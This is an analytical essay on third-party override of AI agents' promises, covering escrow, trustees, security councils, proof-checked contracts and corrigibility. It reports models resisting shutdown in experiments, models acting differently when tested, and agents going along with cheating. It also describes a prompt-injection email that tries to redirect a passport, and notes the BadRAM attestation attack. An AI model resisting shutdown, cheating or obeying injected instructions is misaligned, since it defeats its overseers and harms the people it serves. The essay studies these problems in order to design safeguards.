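Suppose an escrow agent holds the digital key that cancels the engineering firm's booking, with instructions to use it if the agent receives two signed contracts for the same processors on the same dates. The agent compares the documents and acts that afternoon, without considering whether cancelling would be fair. Bribing the agent would achieve little, because anyone with the same documents can check what it did.

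But the developer supplies the documents, and it could get a friendly company to sign a backdated contract. An escrow agent usually has no duty to investigate, so the agreement should let the firm object. Software escrow already works in a similar way. A supplier deposits its source code with an escrow agent, who releases it to the customer if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. These agreements commonly give the supplier a week or two to dispute a release. If it does, the escrow agent keeps the code until the two sides settle or a court or arbitrator decides.

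When a promise has a deadline, this kind of freeze can decide the dispute by itself. If the developer may sell the processors to someone else while the escrow agent waits, it gains as much by alleging a double sale as by proving one. A false allegation gains it very little if it must keep the processors reserved. The agreement should therefore specify what happens to them during a dispute.

An escrow agent is also the wrong person to judge whether the firm is planning a cyberattack. It could be told to cancel when it receives an arbitrator's ruling, but then the arbitrator makes the decision and the escrow agent only carries it out. This arrangement is still useful because someone other than the developer has the key.

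### Trustees take a side

A trustee has more room for judgement but isn't neutral, because the law requires loyalty to the beneficiaries. A trustee for the engineering firm would have to defend a promise that was good for the firm, even if the AI agent had mistakenly quoted a tenth of the proper price, so the developer might as well let the firm hold the override. A trustee for the developer would have the opposite bias. The beneficiaries could instead be those whom a dangerous promise might hurt, such as hospitals exposed to cyberattacks. That trustee would have good reason to look for emergencies, but it would also tend to void promises in doubtful cases, because the firm would bear the loss rather than the hospitals.

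A trustee may not serve its named beneficiary. When a company borrows by selling bonds, a trustee acts for the bondholders, who may number in the thousands, but the company usually chooses and pays the trustee. Congress passed the Trust Indenture Act in 1939 after finding that bond contracts generally let the trustee do nothing after a default unless holders of a large share of the bonds demanded action and agreed to cover its costs. Congress also found that the contracts generally excused trustees from liability for their own negligence (govinfo).

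Under the U.S. Code's *Eligibility and disqualification of trustee*, the borrower and any company under common control with it may never serve as trustee. Most other ties count as conflicts only once the borrower is in default. The trustee then has a conflict if, for example, it has lent the borrower money or the borrower owns 10% of the trustee's voting shares. With some exceptions, it also has a conflict if it represents the holders of another of the borrower's bond issues, because the two groups of bondholders may compete for the same money.

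A trustee with a conflict of interest has 90 days to end the conflict or resign, unless the default ends first. If the trustee does neither, it must tell the bondholders, and anyone who has held bonds for six months can ask a court to remove the trustee. A resignation takes effect only when a successor accepts the job, so it doesn't leave the bondholders without a trustee.

Waiting for a default makes some sense. Until then the trustee mostly handles paperwork, and a bank that also lends to the borrower can do this cheaply. After a default, the bank and the bondholders compete for whatever money is left. The trustee's duties also change then. The U.S. Code's *Duties and responsibility of the trustee* normally limits the trustee before a default to the duties written in the contract, and lets it rely on certificates that meet the contract's requirements. After a default, the trustee must use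 its powers as a "prudent man" would in his own affairs. The contract can't excuse its negligence, but normally protects it from liability for honest errors of judgement.

An override arrangement could copy this change of duties. The holder would follow fixed instructions until someone produced evidence of an emergency, and would then have to investigate and use its judgement. This would keep costs low for the great majority of promises, which nobody disputes.

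The conflict rules would need much shorter deadlines. If the developer asks the holder on 20 June to void the firm's promise, a conflicted holder with 90 days to resign could stay until 18 September, long after the processors were due. For short deals, the holder should resolve any conflicts before the firm spends anything.

Some of the Act's smaller rules would transfer more easily. When bondholders vote to direct their trustee, bonds that belong to the borrower or its affiliates don't count. If customers could vote to replace an override holder, the vote would likewise need to exclude any customers the developer had set up itself. Under the Act, a trustee that has also lent to the borrower must generally set aside any repayments it received in the three months before a default, to share with the bondholders. Similarly, the developer's payments to an override holder could go into a separate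 account until any open dispute had ended.

### Directors who could have blocked a bankruptcy

American property groups often put each shopping centre in a separate company, which borrows against that centre alone. Lenders want this company to stay out of bankruptcy even if the rest of the group fails, because in bankruptcy it can suspend payments on its loan. Some therefore require the company to have two independent managers, both of whom must consent before it files for bankruptcy. These managers hold something close to an override, since they help decide whether the company may seek relief from its promises to the lender.

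General Growth Properties owned or managed more than 200 shopping centres and had $27.3 billion in liabilities when the market for refinancing its loans collapsed. In April 2009 it put 388 of its companies into bankruptcy, including some whose loans weren't due for years. An outside supplier, Corporation Service Company, had provided independent managers for more than 150 of the group's companies. Before the filings, General Growth replaced these managers on many of the boards with two people experienced in restructuring, who voted to file. The original managers learned of their dismissal only afterwards, in a letter dated 16 April, the day of the main filing, which gave 4 March as the effective date.

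Several lenders asked the court to dismiss some of the cases as filed in bad faith. Judge Gropper refused in *In re General Growth Properties, Inc* (2009). He called the firing of the old managers "admittedly surreptitious", but the companies' governing documents didn't prohibit it. General Growth had explained that it wanted managers who understood complex restructurings, and that telling the old ones might have made its plans public.

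His answer about whom the managers served was worse for the lenders. The documents required the managers to consider only the interests of their own company, including its creditors, when voting on a bankruptcy, but only as far as the law permitted. The documents also gave the managers the duties of directors under Delaware law. Directors of a solvent Delaware company owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and here the ultimate shareholder was General Growth. So lenders who thought an independent manager could sit on the board solely to vote against bankruptcy were mistaken.

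Replacing the managers may not have changed the result. The two original managers also voted to file at the companies where they kept their seats. Gropper suggested that they may have done so because of their duty to shareholders. The boards also depended on the group for information. For each company they received a fact sheet, an income statement and a draft resolution, and General Growth's vice chairman described its finances.

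The documents had defined independence carefully, excluding shareholders, employees, customers and their close relatives, with some exceptions for professional managers. But a manager who met every condition could still lose the job suddenly, without the lender knowing.

Lenders changed their contracts afterwards. The American Bankruptcy Institute, a professional association, published advice that managers should owe duties to the borrowing company and its creditors but not to the parent, because contracts that simply referred to state company law were risky. New loan agreements also commonly required that the lender be told before anyone replaced an independent manager, and allowed removal only for cause. Courts limit lenders' control, though. In 2016 an Illinois bankruptcy court refused to enforce a clause that gave a lender a veto over the borrower's bankruptcy with no duty to consider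 the borrower's interests.

The engineering firm therefore shouldn't rely on the developer's independent directors to hold the override. They owe their loyalty to the developer, which will sometimes be better off if the promise ends. A separate board could owe duties to both sides if its mandate clearly imposed them. The firm should also hear about any change in the board's membership before it takes effect. Even two days' notice would let the firm hold back any of the £80,000 it hadn't yet spent.

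### Councils that can rewrite a blockchain

Many blockchain projects give emergency powers to a council drawn from several organisations. A rollup, for example, processes transactions separately from the main Ethereum blockchain and posts the results there. A bug in the code that checks those results could cost users their money, so many rollups have a security council that can change the code. A change takes effect only when enough members sign it with their cryptographic keys.

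The website L2BEAT rates rollups partly on how they control this power. For the middle rating, Stage 1, L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* requires a council of at least eight members and a majority of at least 75%. Members from the same organisation count as one, and all members' names or pseudonyms must be public. Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* reports that at least 26% must also be independent of the project's core team. A council of eight therefore needs three outsiders, which is just enough to block a decision that requires six votes.

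The number of votes required makes a large difference. Suppose an AI agent's promises come under a council of eight. Each member would give way in 40% of the cases where the developer would profit from voiding, and would miss 10% of real emergencies, independently of the others. (These figures are invented.)

| Votes needed to void | Profitable cases in which the council gives way | Real emergencies it misses |
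| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 8 | 41% | 0.04% |
| 5 of 8 | 17% | 0.5% |
| 6 of 8 | 5% | 3.8% |

The engineering firm can tolerate a holder that gives way in about 21% of these cases, so it would accept a threshold of five or six votes. With a threshold of four, the council is no better for the firm than a single member. A council with a threshold of six also gives way less often and misses fewer emergencies than the earlier pairing of a holder with one reviewer, which gave way in 16% of profitable cases and missed 19% of emergencies.

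These results depend on the members deciding independently. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, warns that real council members could collude, or that someone could coerce or hack them all in the same way. He thinks including outsiders helps but is far from perfect.

A council with the minimum of three outsiders would help the engineering firm very little. If the other five members are the developer's investors and suppliers and always vote its way, the developer needs only one of the three outsiders, and would get at least one 78% of the time. With one such insider and seven outsiders, the developer would get the votes it needs only about 10% of the time. The council of Base, a rollup that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started, is closer to the second case, with 11 independent members alongside Coinbase.

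Arbitrum, another rollup, had a different weakness. Nine of its 12 council members could change the code immediately, and seven could do so after a delay. In theory, nine members could step in during the delay to stop a bad change. According to a proposal on the voting site Tally, this offered no real protection, because once seven of the 12 had agreed on a bad change, only five were left to oppose it.

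For its highest rating, Stage 2, L2BEAT lets a council act only on errors that the blockchain can detect, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other. Users must have at least 30 days to withdraw their money before other unwanted changes take effect. In Buterin's calculations, this arrangement is the best choice when the code is very reliable and the worst when it is poor. By the same reasoning, a new AI agent probably needs a council with fairly broad powers, while for a well-tested one, an escrow agent applying a few factual triggers might be enough.

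### A council freezes stolen money

In April 2026 thieves took about $292 million from a cryptocurrency project called Kelp DAO, and some of the money ended up on Arbitrum. During the night of 20–21 April, Arbitrum's council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71.1 million according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council briefly changed some code so that it could send an instruction moving the ether to a holding address as if the instruction came from the thieves, then restored the original code. Only a further vote by holders of Arbitrum's token could release the money.

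Most people who commented on the announcement approved, but several wanted to know when the council would do this again. One noted that the same technique could impersonate any address. Arbitrum DAO's rules allow emergency action only in a "true security emergency", such as a critical vulnerability that could significantly compromise the chain. It isn't obvious that a theft from another project qualifies. The freeze was probably the right decision, but users didn't learn how broadly the council read its mandate until it had acted.

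Stopping the stolen ether from moving took much less time than deciding who should get it. The thieves were reportedly North Korean, and on 1 May lawyers for people with unpaid court awards against North Korea served a notice forbidding Arbitrum to move the ether. The token holders voted to release it for the victims of the theft, with 90.96% in favour (The Block, *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery*, 2026). A court then let the voting process continue without deciding whether the lawyers' clients could claim the money (The Defiant, *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*).

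ForkLog reports that the case treated Arbitrum's organisation as a general partnership, in which each partner can be personally liable for the business's debts. People will hesitate to join an override council if one wrong vote could cost them their savings. But if they risk nothing, a developer can buy their votes more cheaply. A council could instead be a company with its own insurance that holds members liable only for dishonesty or serious carelessness.

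The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives blockchain addresses readable names, has a council whose power is closer to voiding a promise. ENS DAO says the council can only cancel proposals, for example if they conflict with the ENS constitution or voters approved them with malicious intent. It does this during the delay before an approved proposal takes effect. Four of the original council's eight members could cancel a proposal. In July 2026 ENS DAO put forward a successor council that would need five votes to do so. Its members would sign a binding agreement, and those who exceeded the mandate could be removed through a set procedure.

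Whoever has a power to cancel may be able to use it to keep that power. An attacker who took over the original ENS council could have cancelled every proposal, including one to abolish the council. The designers therefore let anyone remove the council's power after two years. An override council should also have an end date, especially if the developer can't easily dismiss its members. The date could fall shortly after the last promise it oversees is due.

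### Can existing AI oversight bodies do this?

No AI company's oversight body appears to have the power to void or uphold an agent's promise to a customer, although some can influence the company in other ways. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most like a trustee. Its members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors, but they serve the company's public mission, not its customers. To cancel an agent's promise, they would have to appoint directors who then told the managers to do it. This would be slow, and the developer would in effect be the one cancelling the promise. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

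OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more direct power. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, it can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. It is a committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI, and its chair, Zico Kolter, doesn't sit on the company's board. The committee could block the release of an agent that makes reckless promises. But even if it got an agent already in use switched off, the agent's promise to the engineering firm would still be binding, and the developer would be in breach.

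In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to this. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match the commitment. These evaluators could learn much more than an arbitrator about why an agent made a bad promise, but their job is to examine models and report on them, not to decide whether contracts stand.

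On 29 September the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor ordinarily checks whether a company follows its own procedures and has no say over the company's deals.

Evaluators and auditors could still help a separate override holder. An evaluator might discover that an agent had sold the same processors to two customers before either customer noticed, and an auditor could check how much of the holder's income came from the developer. But they would need the developer's permission to share their findings, and the developer should give it before it knows what those findings are.

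## Can the third party's ruling hold while the developer controls the model?

Suppose the third party refuses to void the promise to the engineering firm, but the developer has a better offer for the processors and switches the agent off. The promise is still binding, but the firm doesn't get the processors. Chan and colleagues point out this limit in discussing commitment devices, which are mechanisms for enforcing commitments. One such device changes an agent's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour, so that it takes the promised action. The user can defeat this by shutting the agent down. Chan and colleagues are writing about users, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers has at least as much power.

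### What the developer can still do

Residual control is a set of ordinary powers that every developer has, including shutdown. Shutting down an agent stops whatever it hasn't done yet. A payment that left the account yesterday is unaffected, but a delivery due tomorrow won't happen unless the developer reassigns the job.

Retraining is harder to notice. The agent keeps its name and still answers messages, but it may no longer treat the promise as binding, or may interpret it differently. The developer can achieve much the same effect in minutes by changing the agent's instructions or deleting the promise from the notes the agent keeps between sessions.

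Replacing the model can break a promise without anyone intending it. Developers release new models every few months, and a new one has no record of the old one's promises unless somebody supplies it. A list of pending promises should therefore exist outside the agent.

The developer can also withdraw the agent's money or access. When the agent tries to keep its promise on 1 July, the account is empty or the password no longer works.

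None of this voids the promise, so the firm can still sue for breach, but it has to know whom to sue. That is one reason Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which links an agent's actions to a person or company that can answer for them. A ruling can easily remain formally valid, but it is much harder to make sure that the promised thing happens.

The developer can use the same powers to defeat a ruling that ends a promise. If the holder voids a sale of processors to a customer who is planning a cyberattack, a developer that wants the revenue can deliver them anyway, or start a second agent that makes the same sale. The holder therefore needs a way to stop a promise from being carried out, as well as a way to enforce one.

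### What a third party can secure alone

How much the developer's powers matter depends on what the agent promised.

| Promise | What the holder must control beforehand | What the developer can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To pay money already on deposit | The account | Nothing to the deposit |
| To release or delete data in the holder's custody | The only copy, or the only key to it | Use any copy it made earlier |
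| To supply a service over time | The equipment, which it almost never has | Stop at any moment |
| To refrain from an act | Something that the act requires, such as a password | Act by another route |

A ruling is easiest to enforce when the money is already in escrow. If an escrow company holds £50,000 and the third party rules for the firm, the escrow company pays the firm, even if the developer deletes every copy of the agent.

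Data is almost as easy if the firm only wants it back, because the holder can send its copy. A promise to delete the data is weaker, because the holder can destroy its own copy, or the key to an encrypted one, but can't show that no other copy exists. The developer may also have a copy if its agent has ever read the data.

A continuing service is much harder to secure, because the processors are in the developer's building and run on its electricity. The developer's bargaining position also improves as the work goes on. Suppose the firm's calculation takes 30 days and is worthless until it finishes. On day 29 the firm has spent its £80,000 and expects £100,000 the next day, so the developer could threaten to stop and demand almost £100,000 to continue. If an escrow company would pay the firm £50,000 if the work stopped, the firm would pay the developer at most £50,000 to continue. The threat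 would also be less believable, because the developer would lose its deposit by carrying it out.

Backups help even more. If the firm saves its work with the holder every night and can buy the last day of computing elsewhere for £5,000, the developer can't extract more than about £5,000. The holder still can't supply the service, but the firm depends less on one supplier.

An agent's promise not to do something is credible only to the extent that the holder controls the means of doing it. For example, an agent can credibly promise not to make payments above £10,000 if the bank requires the holder's approval for them. But if the agent promises that the developer won't train a new model on the firm's data, and the developer already has the data, the holder controls nothing that the developer needs. One agent's promise also doesn't bind the thousands of other agents the developer may be running.

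### A program that checks every action

Giving or withholding an account's password is a crude way to control an agent, because an agent that needs the password to do its job can also use it to spend everything. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a program called the Airlock that holds money, documents and passwords for an agent. The agent can use them only through the Airlock, and each time it must supply a mathematical proof that what it wants to do complies with the contract.

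The parties first write the contract in a formal language that a computer can check. The contract lists the relevant facts (such as money spent and hotels booked), the clauses that must always be true, the tools the agent may use, the goal, and the conditions under which the contract ends. Each tool comes with a model of everything that might happen while the agent uses it, including outside events such as a hotel cancelling a room.

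Before signing, both sides check the Airlock by remote attestation. In a typical system, the processor takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. Each side compares the fingerprint with that of the published code, so neither has to trust the operator's account of what is running.

The agent then plans and acts as usual, but attaches a proof to every tool call. The Airlock itself writes out the statement that the agent has to prove, because an agent that chose its own could prove something trivial. Leaving aside the time it takes to prepare the proof, the statement is:

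For every state s in which View(s) = v and C(s) is true, D(i, s, s′) is true for at least one s′, and C(s′) is true for every such s′.

Here v is what the agent can see, C(s) means that the clauses hold in state s, and D(i, s, s′) means that using the tool with input i could lead from s to s′. The agent must therefore show that the clauses will hold regardless of what it can't see and how the world responds. The "at least one" condition rules out actions for which the model lists no outcomes, because any claim about all of their outcomes would be trivially true.

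A small proof checker then examines the proof. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the action. If not, the Airlock doesn't act, and the agent gets an error message and can try again. Finding a proof may be hard, but the agent does that work, and nobody has to trust the agent because the proof is easy to check.

### A holiday for 2,000 euros

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. It may book only hotels that an AI model chosen by both sides has rated at least 7 out of 10, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and a separate 300-euro payment, which the agency earns when the job is done.

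The agency's agent in the example is not very honest. It tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but no proof can succeed because there is no rating on record. It asks for a rating twice and gets a 5 both times, because the Airlock keeps the first answer. It then finds the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, and books one night for up to 900 euros.

Next, an email that claims to be from the visa office asks the agent to send the passport to a different address. The agent tries to send it, but the Airlock blocks it because the address isn't the consulate's. The Airlock doesn't have to detect that the email is an attack. The agent also tries to claim its 300 euros, but the claim fails because the visa is still pending. Once the agent can prove that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, it gets the money without the family's approval.

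The Airlock allows any combination of prices that the agent can prove is within the budget. A simpler safeguard, limiting each night to 600 euros, would also keep the total below 2,000, but it would reject one night at 900 and two at 500, which add up to only 1,900.

The budget has to cover charges that arrive late. Before the Airlock asks a payment company to authorise a payment, it records the maximum amount in a ledger. The payment company's limit for each payment is no higher than the amount in the ledger, and the charge is no higher than that limit. The ledger entries add up to at most 2,000 euros, so the charges do too. This remains true even if the Airlock stops running after the contract closes, as long as nobody can authorise new payments and the payment company enforces its limits. The developer therefore can't break the promise not to overspend by switching the agent off.

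Stopping can also break a promise if nobody has planned for it. In another of their examples, a company lets an agent run jobs on rented computers within a budget B. The jobs take time to stop, and keep costing money until they do. The clause therefore requires

b + rh ≤ B

where b is the bill so far, r is now the highest hourly cost of the running jobs, and h is the number of hours needed to stop them. With a budget of 1,000 euros, jobs that cost 50 euros an hour and two hours to stop, the bill can't exceed 900 euros while those jobs are running normally. The Airlock can then end the work without breaking the budget.

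### What the proofs leave open

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent does, and that the agency gets paid only if the goal has been met. If there is a deadline, the Airlock starts either payment or termination by then. They don't prove that the agent will finish the job, or that a bank will complete a transfer.

The proofs rest on seven assumptions, none of which requires the agent to be honest or competent. The proof checker must be sound, the Airlock must run as designed, and the routine it runs between the agent's actions must comply with the clauses. The agent must have no other way to act. The models must include everything the tools can do, the records must stay accurate, and the clauses must capture what the parties wanted.

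The last three seem the hardest to guarantee. A genuine confirmation from a hotel shows that the hotel sent it, but the hotel may give the room to someone else. A contract may require a flight and a hotel without requiring that their dates match. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest making someone responsible for each assumption, such as the payment company for its spending limits. They leave it to future tests to determine whether agents can find the proofs in time and at a reasonable cost.

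Nobody can cancel the travel contract midway at will. The standard contract can end in only three ways. It may never start because a condition is missing. The agent may prove that it has reached the goal and get paid. Or the Airlock may terminate the contract on a condition fixed in advance, in this case the end of 30 days or the refusal of the visa. The family then gets its 300 euros back.

This means the travel contract can't be broken before it expires. But the contract could also allow termination if a third-party holder signs a ruling that the agent made a serious mistake. The Airlock would only need to check the signature. The contract would also have to state what happens to bookings and payments already under way.

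The developer of the agency's agent can still shut it down. The Airlock would refund the agency's 300-euro fee at the deadline but not what the agent has spent, so the family might be left with a 900-euro hotel room and no visa. Letting the family bring in another agent might be better, since the Airlock's guarantees don't depend on which agent makes the request. A shutdown would then only delay the trip. Switching agents wouldn't help the engineering firm, because another agent can't supply the developer's processors.

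It also matters who runs the machine. Attestation can show what software is running, but it can't guarantee that the machine stays on. If the developer hosts the Airlock, it can delay everyone's refunds by unplugging it. A host also has physical access to the hardware. In 2024, researchers demonstrated an attack called BadRAM, which could use about $10 of equipment to tamper with a computer's memory and fake the attestation of AMD's secure virtual machines. AMD issued a fix, but the attack is a good reason to choose a host that doesn't gain from cheating.

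The agent's developer can't see the passport's contents because they never reach the agent. But if the agent sends the information it does see to a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives that information, even though every action needs a proof.

### Keys that nobody holds alone

Shared signing keys are much simpler than the Airlock, and cryptocurrency users have relied on them for years. Suppose the developer's £50,000 deposit is in an account with three keys, one each for the developer, the engineering firm and the holder, and any payment needs two signatures. If the deal goes well, the developer and the firm sign to return the deposit, and the holder does nothing. If they disagree, the holder signs with whichever side is right. Neither the developer nor the holder can take the money alone.

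A related method splits a single key into three shares. Any two holders can sign together without putting the whole key in one place. The result looks like an ordinary signature, so the method also works with systems that accept only one signature.

Requiring two signatures out of three also protects against a shutdown. If the developer deletes the agent along with its key, the firm and the holder can still release the money. If there were only two keys and both were required, the money would be stuck. Suppose each party has a 2% chance of losing its key. The account would then freeze about 4% of the time with two required keys, but only about 0.12% with two out of three.

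This arrangement has a serious weakness when the promise endangers other people. If the firm is planning a cyberattack and the developer wants the money, they can sign together without the holder. For such promises, the account should require the holder's signature and one other, so that the holder can block a payment but can't make one alone. Under this rule, the account freezes about 2% of the time, and the holder could also freeze it by refusing to sign, so after a fixed date the money should return to whoever deposited it.

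Keys can control only things that respond to signatures, such as an account, an encrypted file or a smart contract. The software that assigns the developer's processors could require the key holder's signature, but the developer's technicians could reinstall the software without that requirement.

### Agents trained to obey a ruling

Formal contracts and keys work poorly for promises such as "make reasonable efforts", which an agent would have to interpret as it worked. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes designing AI agents deployed by governments to obey instructions unless that would breach a particular treaty. A developer could similarly train its agent to obey the company unless an order conflicts with the holder's mandate or rulings.

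The article sketches how such an agent might decide. Before accepting a goal or taking a step, the agent looks for provisions it might breach and considers their plausible readings. If the text is unclear, the agent can consult other rules of international law or the rulings of an arbitral body that the treaty has designated. It then estimates the risk of a breach and refuses if the risk exceeds an acceptable level, which the treaty or the arbitral body may set.

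The agent is therefore the first to interpret the text, and a small change in its judgement can change the result. Suppose it must refuse anything with more than a 10% chance of breaking a promise. It estimates that giving the firm's processors to a higher bidder has a 30% chance of breaking one, and refuses. If the developer retrains it and its estimate falls to 8%, it accepts the bid, even though the rule and the text haven't changed.

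This could happen without anyone intending it. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that rewarding models for answers people like, a common training method, can make them favour strained interpretations that suit whoever they work for. Reading the agent's explanation may not reveal this. The article reports experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis in which models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary international law but hadn't used that method to reach their answers.

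A specific ruling leaves much less to interpret. If the holder rules that the agent may not reassign these processors before 31 July, the agent is unlikely to misunderstand. But the developer controls what the agent reads, so it could block the ruling or add a hidden instruction to ignore it. A digital signature would prevent the developer from forging a ruling, but not from hiding one.

The article describes treaty-following agents as a potentially verifiable commitment, and suggests that some promises could become almost irrevocable. That seems too optimistic while the government that deploys an agent can retrain it. The article notes that developers can manipulate a model's answers through further training, hidden prompts or filters. Governments could publish the prompts and the treaty text, but each side would still have to verify that the other's agents were using them. If the agents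 were tested before signing, each side would also have to verify that the other deployed the same agents afterwards, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

Even an agent that can't be corrupted restrains only its own actions. The article raises the question of which agents a treaty should cover, because a government might route a forbidden action through another department's agent. A developer could similarly give the job to an agent without the special training.

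Training an agent to keep promises would still be useful inside a company. *Treaty-Following AI* cites research in which people often got AI agents to cheat without telling them exactly what to do, and the agents went along with requests to cheat much more often than humans did. A sales manager under pressure could probably get an ordinary agent to drop the engineering firm this way. If the agent reliably refused, the manager would have to persuade the model's engineers to retrain it, which would involve more people and leave more evidence.

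### Impossible, visible or costly

Only a few of these arrangements make it impossible for the developer to interfere. They put something out of the developer's reach before anyone relies on the promise. Examples include money in an escrow account or behind shared keys, data the developer has never been able to read, and payments that only a properly isolated Airlock on a neutral host can authorise. This assumes that the hardware is secure and that the holder doesn't help the developer.

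Published prompts, a public register of promises and attestation of the model only make interference visible. Chan and colleagues also propose certification, in which someone verifies claims about an agent and can later revoke the certification. The engineering firm could tell from a changed fingerprint that the developer had altered the model, but a routine security update would also change the fingerprint. One remedy is to keep running the version that made a promise until it has fulfilled that promise. If that version turns out to be dangerous, the developer could ask the holder to approve a replacement.

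Deposits, lawsuits and lost customers make interference costly, and usually nothing else protects a continuing service. These penalties can be much smaller and still deter the developer from retraining its agent if attestation is sure to expose the change.

Training the agent to obey the holder makes breaking the promise more expensive, because the developer must first retrain or replace the agent. The engineering firm can also detect the change if it can check which model is running. None of these methods lets the firm force the developer to deliver the processors. But the firm can ask for a deposit, nightly backups kept by the holder and notice of any change to the agent, and then spend its £80,000 only if these make the risk of losing the processors low enough.

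## Can the AI still be corrected if the developer cannot void its commitments?

The developer's power to switch off or retrain its agent makes the agent's promises harder to believe, but it is also the main protection if the agent misbehaves. A third party that could forbid a shutdown would be dangerous. Giving a third party the power to void the agent's commitments doesn't require giving anyone the power to forbid a shutdown, because voiding a commitment is different from stopping or changing the AI that made it.

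### Stopping, changing and releasing

Stopping means halting the agent or one thing it is about to do. Changing means retraining it, replacing its model or editing its instructions. Releasing means ending the obligation, so that nobody owes the engineering firm any processors.

Suppose that on 28 June the agent starts sending customers' data to strangers. The developer can switch it off within a minute and spend a week retraining it. Neither step requires anyone to decide whether the firm should still get its processors on 1 July. The developer's staff can probably hand them over without the agent.

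This suggests a design in which the developer can stop or change the agent at any time without asking anyone, and the third party that holds the voiding power decides only whether the commitment survives and who bears the loss. If the third party upholds the commitment while the agent is switched off, the developer has to deliver the processors some other way or compensate the firm.

The design makes the agent's promises somewhat less credible. The firm that spends £80,000 to earn £100,000 refuses any deal with more than a 20% chance of failure. In the earlier example, a holder applying a standard such as "serious risk to the public" voided 11.5% of promises. Of the promises the holder does not void, the firm can then accept at most 9.6% failing because the developer stops or changes the agent and nobody delivers. If the firm receives £50,000 whenever it loses the processors, whatever the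 reason, that limit rises to about 32%.

No payment can make up for a broken promise to erase private data, so the design works for such promises only if someone else holds the data, or the key to it, from the start.

### Stopping every agent at once

A safety stop may have to cover many agents. Suppose the developer finds that agents on its most capable model have been getting past the filters on their internet access. Until it knows why, it stops every agent on that model from using tools, the programs and accounts through which an agent acts on the outside world.

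An agent that can't use tools can't send a payment or reserve a processor, so thousands of its promises might fail on the same day. A developer that needed a holder's permission for each promise could not stop the agent in time. Under the design described here, the developer stops the agent first, and the holder deals with the promises afterwards.

The developer might still hesitate to order a stop because of what it would owe. If it has 1,000 open promises, can't keep any of them without the agent and owes £50,000 on each, the stop costs £50 million. But a stop this broad is a poor pretext for escaping one promise. If the developer earns £2,000 on each deal, halting all of them costs it £2 million in profit, while escaping one bad sale would save it £50,000 at most. The holder can therefore charge less for a stop that covers every agent on a model than for one that covers only a single agent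 with one unprofitable promise.

### Does the design fit the definitions of corrigibility?

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates four conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent in 2015. The agent must tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It must tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it evolves.

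None of the four conditions gives the programmers a right to cancel what they owe to somebody else, so an agent can meet all four while the holder decides about the processors. But the rule against deception forbids deceiving only the programmers, and here it should also forbid deceiving the holder.

The condition that the AI must remain correctable is the most demanding. An agent could leave its off switch alone and still make so many promises that shutting it down would bankrupt the developer. The condition also counts against the earlier suggestion that the model version that made a promise should keep running until the promise is fulfilled, with the holder approving any replacement. That protects counterparties, but a developer that finds a dangerous fault should replace the version at once and argue about the promise later.

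Elliott Thornley's 2024 definition adds that the agent should neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. A promise can give the agent a reason to do either. Thornley proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and one with the opposite preference will try to cause it. Suppose an agent cares only about whether the firm gets its processors. It has a reason to resist shutdown if nobody would deliver them afterward, but not if the developer's staff would deliver them just as reliably. If the agent instead cares about the firm's income, and the compensation is higher than the revenue from the work, it has a reason to get itself shut down.

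One solution is to distinguish between conditional and unconditional preferences, as Thorstad does with the example of his dog. The dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent could prefer to keep its promises but still prefer to stop if told to.

Experiments suggest that clear instructions make models less likely to resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them in the prompt to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad considers these results weak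 evidence about catastrophes, since nothing harmful depended on the task. They are more relevant to promises, because a promise gives an agent one more task to finish. The agent's instructions should therefore state plainly that a shutdown order overrides every promise.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists a different set of conditions, from Carey and Everitt. The agent must shut down on request, keep a human informed enough to make that request when it would help, and ensure that shutting down causes no harm. A firm that has already spent £80,000 is harmed when the agent stops, so a deposit that covers part of the firm's loss brings the agent closer to meeting the last condition. Compensation therefore helps with correction as well as credibility. However, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that corrigibility and net benefit to humans are logically independent,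 so an arrangement that keeps the agent corrigible may still not benefit people overall.

### An earlier promise and a later order

A corrigible agent normally follows the latest instruction. Max Harms, who has written a series of posts on corrigibility, left open why today's instruction should take priority over yesterday's. The developer knowing more today can't be the only reason, because people also forget things.

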